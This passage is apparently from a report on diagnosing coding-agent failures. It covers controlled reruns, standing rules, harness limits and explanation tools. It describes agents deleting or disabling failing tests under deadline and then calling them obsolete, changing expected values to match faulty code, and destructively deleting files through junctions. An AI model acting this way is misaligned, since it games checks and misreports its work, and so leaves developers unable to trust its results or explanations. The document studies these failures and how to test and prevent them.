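Testing the agent takes more runs. The developer could return the agent to the point before it wrote the script, ask it to rebuild a practice mirror 30 times, and count how many of its scripts follow the junction. The developer would then repeat the test with a line added to the request saying that the mirror contains junctions. If far fewer scripts followed the junction, the missing information was probably a cause. If the number hardly changed, the agent may not know how its deletion command treats junctions.

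Developers can prevent a similar loss without knowing the answer. This developer had no current copy of the project in a remote repository, and a backup would have limited the damage whatever the agent knew. But the answer helps predict what else might go wrong. An agent that overlooks junctions is a danger mainly on systems that have them, while an agent that doesn't check what its deletion commands will reach could cause damage on any system.

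### Does the agent's own diagnosis help it repair the fault?

When an agent's diagnosis concerns the code, a developer can reasonably give it back to the agent and ask for another attempt. For example, if the agent says refunds are wrong because the code rounds each item separately, the developer can test whether rounding only the total fixes them. A diagnosis of the agent's own behaviour doesn't automatically come with such a test.

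Some earlier results suggest that new evidence helps an agent more than reflection does. The auditing agent in ExplainBench improved explanations by running extra tests. When GPT-4o only reviewed its plan for rule violations before acting, its rule-following score fell slightly. This evidence is indirect because neither experiment measured whether self-diagnosis leads to better repairs.

A direct test of whether a diagnosis helps has to account for second attempts often succeeding without it. In a hypothetical example, an agent fixes the rounding code in 12 of 30 fresh attempts, in 18 of 30 when it also sees the error message from the failed test, and in 19 of 30 when it sees both the message and its own diagnosis. A developer who compared only 12 with 19 would credit the diagnosis with an improvement that came almost entirely from the error message. Adding attempts with another model's diagnosis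 in place of the agent's would show whether it matters that the agent wrote its own.

### When the diagnosis becomes a standing rule

Many coding agents read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that this file was "the most important asset" and needed constant improvement. After a failure, developers may be tempted to ask the agent what went wrong and have it add a rule to the file.

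In the billing case, the agent would probably write a rule such as "Check that a test is obsolete before deleting it." If the deadline caused the deletion, this rule addresses the wrong problem. An agent short of time could follow it by rereading the misleading comment, and then still delete the test.

The rule can also make a wrong diagnosis look right. Because every later session will include the rule, an agent that deletes another test may quote it and say that it failed to check, much as the PocketOS agent quoted its instructions in its confession. The developer might take this as confirmation of the original diagnosis, when the agent has only repeated the rule's wording.

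Some instructions change behaviour much more than others. The "DO NOT ATTACK" section prevented most of Mythos 5's attacks in UK AISI's replay, but telling agents in the simulated office never to lie made no clear difference. Anthropic's reminder about scope lost much of its effect within three turns, so a rule given at the start of a long session may have little effect later on.

A new rule therefore needs the same kind of test as any other suspected influence. The developer can restore the saved task and run it without the rule, with the rule, and with an unrelated rule of similar length. Suppose the agent deletes the test in 18 of 30 runs without the rule, 15 of 30 with it, and 17 of 30 with the unrelated rule. The rule has had no detectable effect, even if the agent mentions it in every run.

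The developer also needs to check whether the agent gets around the rule. An agent forbidden to delete the test might disable it instead, or change the expected refund to match the faulty code, and the rule would look successful if the developer counted only deletions. The developer should also include a test that really is obsolete, to check that the agent will still remove tests when it should. Finally, some of the runs should start late in a long session, when the agent is most likely to stop following a rule.

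Developers can use limits outside the model to prevent some failures without knowing their cause. One of the interviewed developers kept a list of things the agent must never delete. If the harness enforces such a list, it blocks attempts to delete a protected file whatever the agent's reason, although the agent may still find a method that the list doesn't cover. When a failure would be serious, it makes sense to set the limit first and investigate the cause afterwards.

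### Tools that record reasons and evidence

Several tools are meant to give developers a better account of a run than the agent's last message. They differ in whether they record what caused the agent's actions or only collect more of the agent's statements.

*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) presents a system that explains failed runs. GPT-4 sorts each failure into one of five categories and writes an explanation with recommended fixes, and the system adds a diagram of the run. In a test with twenty people, the ten software developers identified the root cause 89% of the time with the system's report, 68% with an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and 42% with the raw transcript alone. They took about three minutes with the report and more than eight with the transcript.

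The report made failures easier to understand, but a second model wrote its explanations. Its "counterfactual analysis" describes changes meant to turn failure into success, without rerunning the agent to test them. The automatic classifier also put six of the 32 failures in the wrong category, and an explanation based on the wrong category could be clear but false.

The label given to a failure can be mistaken for its cause. Joshi classified 18 of the 32 failures, the most common category, as exceeding the limit on iterations without progress. But the experiment deliberately limited some runs to one or two iterations, so the limit itself may have caused some of these failures. Comparing failure rates at different limits, with everything else unchanged, would test this. The paper's breakdown of causes is also inconsistent, because its table lists one planning failure while its discussion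 attributes 43.8% of failures to planning.

A harness can instead require a reason before it runs a command. In one experimental design, the agent must label every shell command (for example, as collecting information, changing files or undoing an earlier change) and explain its purpose in a sentence. The harness rejects any command that lacks the label or the explanation. It can also catch some contradictions automatically, such as when a command labeled as collecting information deletes a file.

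This produces more statements rather than a record of causes. In the billing case, the log might contain the deletion with the label "changing files" and the reason the user has already heard, "the test is obsolete". But a reason written at the time has some advantages over one given afterward. The agent writes it before it knows the result, the harness can save it where compaction won't remove it, and the user can read it even if the vendor hides the reasoning. If the agent wrote "can't fix this before five" at the time and "obsolete" a day later, the developer would know that its explanation had changed.

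The order in which the agent writes these fields also matters. A reason written after the command can't have influenced the command's wording, even though both are written before the harness runs the command. Putting the reason first at least allows it to influence the action.

*Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems* (Aryan and Ekaputra) describes a small coding agent that records its runs in a provenance graph. The graph stores each action, the tool and files it used, and a link to the action before it. Developers can query the graph with questions such as "why", "why not" and "what if".

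The answer to a "why" question is the sequence of actions in the run. Aryan and Ekaputra call this a causal chain, but its links record only the order of the actions. In the billing case, the deletion would link back to the last failed test run, then to the edit before it, and eventually to the agent listing the files. Listing the files almost certainly didn't cause the deletion. The graph makes the log easier to search but adds no evidence about what influenced the model.

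The "why not" answers are different, because they explain why the system blocked a command. Ordinary software checks each risky command against a set of policies and, if it refuses the command, records the policy and the reason, such as a ban on network commands. Because the same software makes the decision and writes the record from the same rule, the recorded reason is the cause of the refusal, barring a bug. A developer who needs dependable explanations for certain decisions, such as whether an agent may delete a database, can therefore have ordinary code make them.

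For "what if" questions, the system finds other actions that used the same files and marks them as candidates for a rerun. It can't yet rerun them, so the developer still has to change the suspected cause and see what the agent does.
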